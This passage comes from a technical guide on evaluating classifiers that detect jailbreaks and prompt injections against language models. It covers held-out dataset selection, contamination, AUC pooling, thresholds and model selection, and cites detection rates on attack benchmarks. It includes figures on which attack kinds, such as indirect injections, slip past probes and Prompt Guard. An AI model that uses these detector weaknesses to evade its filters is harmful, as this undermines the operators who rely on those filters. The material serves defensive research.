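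JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

The distance between two datasets is 0 if their shares in each cluster are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. If one dataset is split evenly between two clusters and the other lies entirely in one of them, the distance is about 0.31. As expected, the two test sets that combine public sources were relatively close to several of the training sets.

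Distance between datasets in activation space mostly reflects subject matter and may miss differences in labelling or difficulty. AdvBench and HarmBench are close together in activation space, yet Fomin's probe caught most of the examples in AdvBench and less than half of those in HarmBench. As another check, Fomin recommends a classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from. Fomin also advises choosing datasets that differ in format and route of attack.

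### Class balance, size and coverage

The held-out datasets together need enough examples of both classes. A single dataset may contain only one class, but scoring it then takes some care. The five test datasets of Hassan and colleagues contain 4,243 malicious prompts and 1,097 benign ones. With that balance, a filter that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.89, while their basic system got 0.757. Of the benign prompts, 887 come from the two datasets that probably overlap with the training data, so the reported false positive rate of 30.7% may be too low for new sources.

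In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the researchers trained on four sources of jailbreaks and held out five others, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The test set is even more lopsided, with about 97% of its 3,296 prompts malicious and roughly 100 benign. If the true false positive rate were 5%, the rate measured on so few benign prompts could easily fall anywhere from 1% to 9%.

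The margin of error for a classifier's accuracy on a single dataset is about 5 percentage points if the dataset has 400 prompts, like HarmBench, and about 20 points if it has 25. Once a dataset has a few hundred examples of each class, adding another dataset usually helps more than adding examples from the same one, unless the developer needs to measure a very low false positive rate.

Training data, like test data, should cover every format the filter will receive. It should include both attacks and harmless examples in each format, or the classifier may learn that the format itself is a sign of attack, as probably happened with APIGen-MT. The benign test data should also resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* uses ToxicChat and WildChat to represent what people send to deployed chatbots, alongside Dolly, a curated set of instructions.

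### Text the language model has already read

Holding out a dataset keeps it out of the probe's training data, but the underlying language model may have been trained on it. AdvBench appeared in 2023 and Llama-3.1 in 2024, and nearly all the datasets that David and colleagues used are freely available online. A model might represent memorised prompts differently from new ones. It is unclear whether this makes the probe's task easier, and none of these studies measured it.

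The risk is more direct when the starting model is a safety classifier. Hassan and colleagues built their detectors by further training Prompt Guard 2, a small model that Meta had already trained on jailbreaks and injections. They kept their five test datasets out of this further training, but Meta may have used some of them to train Prompt Guard 2.

The safest precaution is to include at least one test dataset that is unpublished or newer than the model. LLMail appeared in 2025, so it cannot be in Llama-3.1's training data, but it could be in the training data of Qwen-3.5, which came out in 2026. A developer who changes the underlying model should check the dates again.

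### Fixing the choice before seeing any scores

A developer who picks the test datasets after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that, among methods that predict future values from past ones, 46% could come first and 77% could come in the top three with a suitable choice of four datasets. In the same study, using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) deliberately demonstrates the problem with a worthless method that beats the standard one on all 20 of the datasets its inventors chose to report.

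The remedy is to write down each dataset's role, and the reason for it, before training the first classifier. At that stage the developer can safely read examples, count labels, remove duplicates and measure how similar the inputs are. Choosing by a mechanical rule leaves less room to pick datasets in the hope of good results. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used their latest experiments for one test and wells at the edges of the plates for another. They chose edge wells because earlier work had found them more exposed to their surroundings. A developer of prompt filters could hold out the most recently published datasets.

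If the developer changes the classifier after seeing its score on a test dataset, that dataset has become validation data, and the next version needs a new test dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is harder to manipulate because every dataset is scored, but a developer can still cherry-pick by dropping a difficult dataset from the pool without reporting it.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a company wants to build a filter on Llama-3.1-8B for an assistant that answers questions, reads email and calls software tools. The assistant doesn't have a password to protect, so the company leaves out Mosscap and Gandalf. It divides twelve other public datasets as follows.

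| Role | Dataset | Examples | Malicious | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | Injections in emails, tables and code |
| Training | jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts from one source |
| Training | AdvBench | 520 | 100% | Plain harmful requests |
| Training | AgentDojo | 5,000 | 99% | Attacks on agents that use tools |
| Training | xLAM | 5,000 | 0% | Harmless tool use, to balance AgentDojo |
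| Training | Dolly | 10,000 | 0% | Everyday questions |
| Validation | Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | Both classes, from a new source |
| Validation | HarmBench | 400 | 100% | A new collection of a known kind of attack |
| Test | LLMail | 9,998 | 100% | Injections in emails, newer than the model |
| Test | Enron | 10,000 | 0% | Real emails, for the false positive rate |
| Test | InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | Attacks hidden in tool outputs |
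| Test | APIGen-MT | 2,500 | 0% | Harmless conversations with tool use |

Malicious examples make up 54% of the training set, 44% of the validation set and 47% of the test set. The test set covers email and tool use, where a successful attack could do the most damage. It includes both attacks and harmless examples for each.

Enron was the hardest dataset to place. BIPIA has only about 700 harmless examples, so the filter may learn to treat emails as suspicious. Training on Enron would help prevent that, but it would leave the company with no new source of harmless email for the test. If the company can label a few hundred of its own emails, it should test on those and move Enron to training.

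xLAM and APIGen-MT both come from the software company Salesforce, which raises the question of whether to merge them. The results of David and colleagues suggest not. Their probes trained on xLAM and still flagged almost all of APIGen-MT, so training on one evidently gives little help with the other.

The validation data contain no tool use and little that resembles the company's email, so they are a poor guide to which version of the filter handles tool use and email best. The company could add a dataset of each kind to the validation data, or choose between versions by leaving out each training dataset in turn. It should not take datasets from the test set, because it would then have no untouched data for testing the two uses it cares about most.

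## Scoring classifiers on held-out datasets

Each of the four test datasets in the company's plan contains only one class, so none has an AUC. The company has to decide how to score each dataset, how to combine the scores and where to set the threshold, and these decisions can change which filter looks best. The table below gives five scores for each of the five probe designs of David and colleagues. The AUCs cover the seven mixed datasets, the accuracy covers all 29, and the last two columns are plain averages over datasets.

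| Probe design | Mean per-dataset AUC | Pooled AUC | Accuracy, all prompts | Attacks caught, 9 all-malicious datasets | False positive rate, 13 all-benign datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% | 81.3% | 21.9% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% | 76.2% | 19.3% |
| Network, plain average | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% | 69.3% | 18.5% |
| Network, attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% | 74.9% | 12.0% |
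| Network, highest values | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% | 71.3% | 11.1% |

Four of the five designs come first on at least one measure.

### Datasets with only one class

AUC is undefined on a dataset with only one class. Accuracy is still defined, but it equals recall (the share of attacks caught) if every example is malicious, and one minus the false positive rate if every example is benign.

Neither number means much alone, since a filter that flagged everything would score 100% on each all-malicious dataset and 0% on each all-benign one. The last-token probe has both the highest recall and the highest false positive rate in the table, so it may simply flag more prompts of every kind.

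A fair comparison of recall requires equal false positive rates. Fomin compared a probe with Meta's PromptGuard 2, which flagged 0.4% of benign prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and PromptGuard caught 48.5%, but the probe also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. When Fomin raised the threshold until the probe flagged only 0.4% of benign prompts, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks. The ranking also reversed on indirect injections, where the probe's recall fell from 66.7% to 20.5%, below PromptGuard's 37.3%. The probe kept its lead only on plain harmful requests.

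The company could also compute an AUC for a pair of test datasets, such as the attacks in LLMail against the harmless emails in Enron. This is reasonable with a fixed holdout, because one classifier scores both datasets. But the classifier could raise its AUC by using any difference between LLMail and Enron, including formatting.

### Pooled and per-dataset AUC

Suppose a classifier scores four prompts from each of two held-out datasets.

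| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Benign prompts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Tool outputs | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.75 |

Within each dataset, every malicious example scores above every benign one. In the pooled data, both malicious emails score below both benign tool outputs, so 4 of the 16 pairs are in the wrong order. A threshold of 0.5 would miss every malicious email and flag every benign tool output, giving 50% accuracy. The best single threshold gets 75%, while a separate threshold for each dataset gets 100%.

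Something similar seems to have happened to the plain-average network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its mean per-dataset AUC was 0.844, but its pooled AUC was 0.747. The two linear probes each lost only 1.8 points between the two measures. David and colleagues conclude that the non-linear probes rank examples well within each dataset but give scores that are not comparable between datasets. The two measures also weight the datasets differently, which probably explains part of the gap. AgentDojo, which has about 50 benign prompts, makes up a seventh of the mean but has little influence on the pooled AUC.

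Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes the problem worse, since a different classifier scores each dataset. According to *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012), merging predictions from different models assumes that the models are calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 from any of them indicates the same probability. Most of a pooled AUC depends on that assumption, because most of the malicious-benign pairs compare scores from different classifiers. Judging by the dataset sizes, only about one in eight of the pairs behind David and colleagues' pooled AUCs comes from a single dataset, and about one in fifty for Fomin, who also included the single-class datasets.

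Fomin's pooled AUC of 0.912 almost entirely measures how well the probes rank attacks from one dataset against harmless prompts from another. Many of these pairs are easy to rank, such as a request for a weapon and a question about hardwood. Within single datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

Which AUC matters depends on the decisions the classifier will support. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) argue that when doctors use a risk model to choose whom to treat at a particular hospital, the AUC within hospitals is the most relevant. By the same logic, a company that filters only email should look at AUCs within email datasets. For a company that applies one threshold to email, chat and tool outputs, comparisons between datasets matter too, so the pooled AUC is informative.

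*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that averaging per-dataset AUCs removes the bias caused by pooling but gives high variance when the datasets are small. One remedy is to weight each dataset by its number of malicious-benign pairs, but for David and colleagues' seven mixed datasets, this would give jayavibhav about 44% of the weight and deepset about 0.1%. A plain mean, with the separate AUCs listed beside it, is easier to interpret.

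### Fixed and recalibrated thresholds

A high AUC within a dataset is useful only if the developer can find a good threshold for that dataset. Fomin found the threshold with the highest F1 on each mixed dataset. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav.

That range somewhat overstates the problem. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by less than one point on jayavibhav and SafeGuard, but by 8 points on deepset and 17 on BIPIA. The low threshold for BIPIA is also partly due to its class balance. Since 95% of its prompts are malicious, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98, so a threshold near zero is bound to do well. The deepset result is better evidence that the scores themselves shifted, because only 37% of its prompts are malicious.

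David and colleagues argue for using the same threshold on all held-out datasets. A developer who ships a probe to a new customer has no labelled data from that customer, so evaluators shouldn't use labels from a held-out dataset to tune the threshold. If they do, the score reflects the tuning as well as the probe. This argument is convincing for a filter that has to work on an unfamiliar source from the first day.

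It doesn't justify the value of 0.5, though. Both prompt studies gave the two classes equal total weight in training, so 0.5 is a natural threshold when attacks and harmless prompts are equally common. In real traffic attacks are rare, so most developers would choose a higher threshold. They could set it using held-out predictions for the training datasets, for example so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and keep it fixed for the test datasets.

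The argument for recalibrating is that many companies can do it easily. Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate requires only harmless prompts from the new source, and ordinary traffic consists almost entirely of those. With 1,000 of them, the company would choose the threshold that flags ten, and the true false positive rate would probably be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Fifty harmless prompts, as in AgentDojo, are too few, because a single false positive is already a rate of 2%.

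Recalibrated scores thus describe a filter that the company adjusts after collecting some data from each source. The evaluator should set the threshold on one part of the held-out dataset and measure the false positive rate on another, because on the same data the rate would match the target automatically. Recalibration also can't fix a classifier's poor ranking of examples. With a threshold set for 1% false positives on each mixed dataset, David and colleagues' five designs caught only 39% to 46% of attacks on average.

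David and colleagues attribute the failure of all five designs on APIGen-MT to an extreme shift in the scale of the scores. Recalibrating to a higher threshold would stop the false positives, but APIGen-MT contains no attacks, so it can't be used to test whether the filter would still catch them.

### Scores that depend on class balance

F1 can change greatly between datasets even if the classifier's error rate on each class stays the same. A detector that catches 80% of positives and flags 10% of negatives has an F1 of 0.84 if half the examples are positive, 0.62 if 11.5% are, and 0.15 if 1.1% are.

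Those two lower rates come from real video data. Hinduja and colleagues list how often each facial movement occurs in five datasets. Raised cheeks appear in 49.8% of the labelled frames in BP4D+, a general dataset, but only 11.5% in UNBC, which shows people with shoulder pain. For a raised upper lip, the figures are 64.8% and 1.1%.

The researchers held out each dataset in turn and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. For raised cheeks, F1 was 0.848 on BP4D+ and 0.419 on UNBC, while AUC was 0.931 on BP4D+ and 0.837 on UNBC. The network was somewhat worse at ranking the UNBC frames, but much of the drop in F1 probably came from the lower base rate and an unsuitable threshold.

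Random splits produce a milder version of the same effect. When the researchers split the people in BP4D+ at random, the share of frames with tightened eyelids ranged from 60% to 72% across the three folds. The average 95% margin between folds was about half as large for AUC (±0.034) as for F1 (±0.065). With five folds, and so fewer people in each test set, the margins grew to ±0.051 for AUC and ±0.099 for F1.

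Average precision, which summarises the trade-off between recall and the share of flags that are correct over all thresholds, also depends on the share of malicious prompts in a dataset. A random ranking's average precision roughly equals that share, so it would be about 0.95 on BIPIA and 0.40 on Qualifire. In Fomin's tests, BIPIA had the lowest AUC of the six mixed datasets, but Qualifire had the lowest average precision, 0.719.

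### A bias from leaving data out

Removing a dataset shifts the average label in the training data away from that dataset's own labels. Let the pool have N examples, of which a share μ is malicious, and let dataset i have nᵢ examples and a malicious share μᵢ. After removing it, the malicious share of the training data is

μ₋ᵢ = μ + nᵢ(μ − μᵢ) / (N − nᵢ)

Austin and colleagues proved that the test label and the average training label have a perfect negative correlation when each test set is a single example. A predictor that ignores its input and outputs the average training label then gets the worst possible AUC, and one that outputs the negative of that average gets an AUC of 1. This bias affects real models to different degrees. On random data, where the correct AUC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests averaged 0.48. The bias can therefore make one kind of model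 look worse than another when neither has any predictive ability.

Extending this result to whole datasets is an inference from the formula. In Fomin's pool, a probe that has learned nothing and outputs the malicious share of its training data would score every Mosscap attack 0.41 and every Dolly question 0.52. Every attack would therefore rank below every question, and the same would happen with any other pair of all-malicious and all-benign datasets. The pooled AUC over the single-class datasets would be 0, although the probe is merely uninformative.

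The closest experimental support comes from an eye-tracking study, *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026), which simulated recordings with no signal and held out all of a participant's recordings together. When every participant had recordings of both classes, the pooled AUC averaged 0.49 to 0.50. When each participant had recordings of only one class, like a single-class dataset, the average fell to 0.43 or 0.44, and to 0.39 when one class was rarer. Comparing only scores from the same fold, with a similar mix of classes in every fold, brought the average back to about 0.50.

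Equal class weights should remove the simplest form of this bias from both prompt studies. Neither study tested for a subtler form, which may remain because balancing the classes over the whole pool does not balance them within each format. For example, holding out Enron leaves mostly malicious emails in Fomin's training data, while holding out LLMail gives Enron's harmless emails more weight.

A shift that moves all of a dataset's scores equally doesn't change the AUC within that dataset, but it can change the pooled AUC. Austin and colleagues warn against correcting for this by standardising each classifier's scores against its predictions on its own training data. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, the correction produced AUCs above 0.8 on random data when one class was very rare.

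### Weighted, plain and worst-case averages

Averages over datasets can weight every example equally or every dataset equally. According to Baygin and colleagues, the first measures performance on a random held-out example and the second on a random group. In their example, a classifier has an accuracy of 90% on a fold of 10 examples and 80% on a fold of 90. The plain average is 85%, and the average weighted by fold size is 81%. For F1, the plain average is lower, at 73.3%, compared with 79.6% when the examples are pooled.

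The choice between a weighted and a plain average changes which of David and colleagues' probes scores best. The highest-value network has the best weighted accuracy, 82.1% against 81.0% for the attention network. In a plain average over the 29 datasets, the attention network leads 81.3% to 79.6%. Much of the reversal comes from two datasets. The highest-value network does better than the attention network on BIPIA, which has 15,000 prompts, and far worse on InjecAgent, which has 1,020.

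Noise from the smallest datasets would probably add little to a plain average, though David and colleagues don't report one because they think this noise would dominate it. In their data, the smallest dataset, Scam, has 25 prompts, so its accuracy has a standard error of at most 10 points. Because Scam makes up only 1/29 of the average, it adds a standard error of about 0.3 points, compared with about 5 points from the differences between datasets.

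A more basic problem with weighting by size is that researchers mostly choose the sizes themselves. David and colleagues sampled 10,000 of OpenOrca's roughly 3 million examples. Their weighted average describes a mixture of prompts that no deployed filter will receive. A company that knows its traffic is, say, 70% chat and 30% email should use those weights. Otherwise, the plain average is the better default for a claim about new datasets.

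Both averages can hide failures, so the evaluator should also report each classifier's worst dataset. All five probe designs did worst on APIGen-MT. That result rules out all five for harmless conversations of that kind, at least at a threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't help to choose between them. Worst cases are comparable only between classifiers tested on the same datasets, because adding a dataset can lower the minimum score but never raise it.

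### Uncertainty across datasets

With only a few held-out datasets, two standard errors either way is too narrow an interval for a claim about new ones. If K per-dataset scores have a standard deviation s, a 95% interval for their mean is

mean ± t · s / √K

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For seven datasets t is 2.45, noticeably more than the usual 1.96, because seven scores give only a rough estimate of s.

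| Probe design | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.164 | ±0.152 (0.66 to 0.97) |
| Network, attention | 0.918 | 0.057 | ±0.053 (0.87 to 0.97) |

These intervals are 0.30 and 0.11 wide, compared with 0.004 for Fomin's interval, which treats prompts as independent. The two wider intervals are still approximate, partly because AUC cannot exceed 1.

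The two intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether one design is better, because both were scored on the same datasets. A better test is to subtract one score from the other on each dataset and compute an interval for the mean difference. David and colleagues publish enough detail to do this for accuracy on all 29 datasets. The attention network is 4.4 points more accurate than the last-token probe on average, with an interval of ±9.9 points. Most of that lead comes from xLAM, where the difference is 92 points. Without xLAM, the lead would average 1.3 points.

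Resampling can replace the t-interval if it draws whole groups. Hinduja and colleagues resampled people rather than video frames. Mozaffari and Nadi also retrained the classifier on each resampled set of participants, because reusing the original scores leaves out how much the classifier would change. In their simulations the resulting intervals were too wide, with nominal 95% intervals covering the true value 99.7% of the time. Resampling people or prompts within one held-out dataset shows only how precisely the evaluator has measured performance on that dataset.

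### A minimal report

The right-hand column gives the results for the last-token probe of David and colleagues.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| AUC with random folds | 0.998 |
| Mean per-dataset AUC, with its interval and the number of datasets | 0.814 ± 0.152, 7 mixed datasets |
| Pooled AUC, with the datasets it covers | 0.796, the same 7 datasets |
| Recall on all-malicious datasets, average and lowest, with the threshold | 81.3% and 43.0% (HarmBench), 9 datasets, threshold 0.5 |
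| False positive rate on all-benign datasets, average and highest, with the threshold | 21.9% and 99.6% (APIGen-MT), 13 datasets, threshold 0.5 |
| Recall at a recalibrated threshold, with the target false positive rate | 38.9% at 1%, 7 mixed datasets |
| Accuracy, plain and weighted by size | 76.9% and 77.5%, 29 datasets |
| Size, malicious share and score of every held-out dataset | A table with 29 rows |

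## Selecting a model with held-out datasets

Model selection means choosing between versions of a classifier. The developer of a probe has to pick a layer, a token position, a design and settings such as the penalty on large weights. The developer of a neural network also has to pick a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. The developer trains many versions, scores each on labelled data and keeps the best.

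The choice of layer and token position can greatly affect how well a probe performs on new datasets. Fomin tested seven combinations on Llama-3.1-8B. With LLMail held out, a probe on layer 27 caught 84.0% of LLMail's attacks when it read the token that ends the user's message, but 24.1% when it read the last token of the whole prompt, four tokens later.

### Three selection methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to choose a model, each based on a different assumption about the new domain. Suppose a developer has 14 training datasets and 20 candidate settings.

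*Training-domain validation* splits each dataset into a large part for training and a small part for validation. The developer trains one classifier per setting, which takes 20 training runs, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation parts. Like random cross-validation, this method assumes that new data will be distributed much like the training data.

For each setting, *leave-one-domain-out selection* trains 14 classifiers, each on all but one of the 14 datasets, and averages their scores on the datasets left out. The developer then retrains on all 14 datasets with the best setting, which brings the total to 281 runs. The assumption is that the new domain comes from the same meta-distribution as the training domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that meta-distribution.

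*Oracle selection* keeps the classifier that scores best on labelled examples from the test domain. A developer facing a new domain has no such labels, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare algorithms. It does show how much better a choice was available among the candidates. They allowed only one evaluation on the test domain per setting, because with unlimited access, a developer could train on that domain.

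"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm designed to generalize to new domains is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. Otherwise, researchers may tune the settings on the test data and credit the algorithm with the improvement that came from tuning.

### The DomainBed experiment

To compare the methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image benchmarks with three to six domains each. In one benchmark, PACS, the domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They tested plain training, which minimises the error on the pooled data, and eight other algorithms, most of them designed for new domains. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times. They trained 45,900 networks for the July 2020 version.

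The table gives the accuracy of plain training on the hidden domains.

| Benchmark | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
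| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

Training-domain validation beat leave-one-domain-out selection by 3.2 points, but Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of them. Without that benchmark, the difference is 0.8 points for plain training and between 0.2 and 2.5 points for the other eight algorithms. Training-domain validation scored higher with all nine, so its advantage on these benchmarks is probably real, though usually small.

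The version published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz again found that training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out selection, and that the oracle improved plain training by 2.3 points.

In both versions, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average when both used the same selection method. Comparing algorithms under different selection methods can produce a much larger gap. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% with oracle selection, 18 points above the 52.0% that plain training scored with training-domain validation. With training-domain validation, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8%.

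### Why leave-one-domain-out selection can choose badly

This result is surprising, because leaving out a domain imitates the real task more closely than a random split does. Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in two colours, shows how leaving out a domain can go wrong. A classifier that relies on shape is right about 75% of the time in every domain. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

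When the 90% domain is hidden, colour matches the label only 45% of the time on average in the other two domains. A network trained on those two therefore learns to use shape and gets about 75% accuracy on the hidden domain. It also scores well under training-domain validation.

With two domains, leave-one-domain-out selection trains on one at a time and tests on the other. A network trained only on the domain where colour matches the label 80% of the time learns to rely on colour, and scores 10% on the other domain. A network trained only on the domain where colour matches the label 10% of the time learns the reverse rule and scores 20%, for an average of 15%. A setting so poor that the network learns nothing would score 50% and be selected, and the network would still perform at chance after retraining on both domains with that setting.

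The same thing happens when the 80% domain is hidden. When the 10% domain is hidden, the network learns to rely on colour from both training domains, so it scores about 10% whichever selection method the developer uses. By this reasoning, plain training should average about 53% with training-domain validation and 37% with leave-one-domain-out selection. The actual averages were 52.0% and 34.2%, so this explanation is probably correct.

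Having so few domains causes this problem. Going from 14 training datasets to 13 usually changes much less than going from two to one, but a large pool can have the same problem with a kind of data that only one or two of its datasets cover. In the company's plan, AgentDojo supplies nearly all the malicious tool use and xLAM all the harmless tool use. With xLAM left out, a classifier may learn that tool use means an attack. Choosing settings by their xLAM score would then favour those that learn little about tool use, although the final classifier will train on both datasets.

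Noise is another likely reason. An average over three or four held-out domains can vary by several points, while a validation score from thousands of examples from the training domains is very stable. If the validation score ranks settings roughly correctly, its stability can outweigh its bias. Training-domain validation also scores the network the developer will ship, so it can detect a training run that went badly. Leave-one-domain-out selection scores other networks and then trains a new one.

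### Later benchmarks

Researchers have not settled on one method. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) used training-domain validation for some image datasets, a separate validation domain for others and the oracle for Colored MNIST. They distinguish two ways a new domain can differ. In a *diversity shift*, it has features that the training data lack, such as the brushstrokes of a painting. In a *correlation shift*, familiar features relate differently to the label, as the colours do in Colored MNIST. Most of the algorithms they tested beat plain training on at most one kind of shift.

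Prompt datasets can have both diversity shifts and correlation shifts. An attack in an unfamiliar file format is a diversity shift, while harmless tool use is a correlation shift for a filter trained on data where tool use is mostly malicious. Training-domain validation is riskier under a correlation shift, because a shortcut that works throughout the training data also scores well on validation data from the same domains.

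However, Colored MNIST is an extreme case. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes three artificial time-series benchmarks with a similar reversal, and plain training lost 58 to 79 points on them between familiar and new domains. On the six real benchmarks scored by accuracy, it lost 5 to 33 points. The selection results without Colored MNIST are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary data.

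Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) ran the most recent large comparison, *HAROOD*, training 88,320 networks with 16 algorithms to recognize human activities from motion sensors. Models chosen by oracle selection scored nearly 2 points higher than those chosen by training-domain validation, and the ranking of the algorithms stayed largely the same. Part of the 2 points must be luck, because the researchers reported the same test scores that the oracle used to pick the models. They did not try leave-one-domain-out selection, so their results don't help to decide between it and training-domain validation.

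An oracle gains less when it must choose one model for several test domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured its advantage over ordinary selection on four groups of three image domains. The advantage was 0.07 to 1.26 points when the oracle chose a model for each domain separately, and it shrank by 35% to 79% when the oracle chose one model for all three. Developers of prompt filters should likewise choose one version for all the held-out datasets, since choosing a different version for each would give a score that no single filter could achieve.

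### When the cross-validation ranking carries over

Training-domain validation can work even if every score falls on the new domain, provided that the best version on familiar data is still the best on new data. To see how often this holds, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 image models. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples from its training dataset and on a different dataset. In many cases the results lay close to a line:

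Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 61%. The constants a and b depend on the pair of datasets.

The line often fit the results closely. It explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a remake of it. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. For wildlife photos from new cameras, it explained 88.1% for models pretrained on a large image collection and 53.6% for models trained from scratch. In several of these tests, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the line rather than off it. When this happens, a developer can safely choose settings by cross-validation.

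Tissue slides from different hospitals were a clear exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Heavy data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

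*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. In such cases, selecting models by their score on familiar data would discard the ones that do best on new data. The paper adds that researchers who select this way would never notice the problem, because they don't test the discarded models on new data.

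These findings are compatible. The ranking should carry over to held-out datasets if all the candidates rely on similar features and some learn them better, but it can reverse if the candidates differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, as the format reader and the content reader do in the toy case.

Probes also have nearly identical cross-validation scores, which makes them harder to compare. Of Fomin's four main language models, Llama-3.1-8B came last in cross-validation but second on held-out datasets. Even if probes follow a line like Miller's, differences of a few thousandths are too small to show where a probe falls on it.

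Before choosing between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, a developer can run both on five very different versions of the classifier and compare the rankings. With 17 datasets, LODO takes 85 training runs. If the two rankings agree, cross-validation is probably good enough for comparing the remaining versions.

### Separate validation domains

A compromise is to reserve one or more whole datasets for choosing between versions, and others for the final test. Like training-domain validation, this takes one training run per version, but unlike that method it can penalise shortcuts. The organisers of VisDA, a contest in transferring classifiers from synthetic images to real ones, used this approach. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organisers couldn't publish the test labels,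 and that the training images were too different from the test images to help much. The organisers therefore released a labelled validation set that differed from both.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, designed validation domains to lie between the training and test domains. In one experiment on hospital data, they added an artificial feature that copied the correct label but was sometimes wrong. In one version, the feature was wrong 0%, 10% and 20% of the time in the three training domains, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the test domain.

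We can see why this helps by comparing a model that uses only the artificial feature with one that doesn't use it and is right 75% of the time.

| Model | Training domains | Validation domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the artificial feature | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Someone using training-domain validation would pick the first model, while someone using the validation domain would pick the second. Zhang and colleagues could choose such a suitable validation domain because they had created the shift themselves. A developer has to guess how future data will differ, and a validation dataset that differs in some other way may be misleading.

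Fomin's results show how badly selecting a model with held-out datasets can work. In the company's plan, Qualifire and HarmBench are the validation datasets, and the test datasets include LLMail, Enron and InjecAgent. The table gives Fomin's average held-out accuracy for each group.

| Layer and token | Validation datasets | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 31, end of message | 60.3% | 84.3% |
| 31, last token | 73.0% | 69.5% |
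| 27, end of message | 61.5% | 89.6% |
| 27, last token | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| 25, end of message | 61.4% | 85.0% |
| 23, end of message | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| 19, end of message | 62.6% | 77.2% |

Choosing by validation results would select the combination that does worst on the test datasets. Reading the last token improves results on the plain harmful requests in HarmBench but makes them much worse on the injections in LLMail. Fomin's probes trained on 16 datasets at a time and the company's would train on six, so the numbers would differ. The reversal is still a strong reason to add email and tool use to the validation data.

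Reserving a dataset for validation also leaves one fewer for training. You et al. object similarly to choosing models with labelled data from the target domain, since training on those data often gives better results. One way around this is to choose a setting using the validation datasets, then retrain with that setting on the training and validation data together.

If the developer has unlabelled examples from the new domain, another option is to reweight the familiar validation data to resemble them. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the familiar data and q(x) its probability in the new domain. Then

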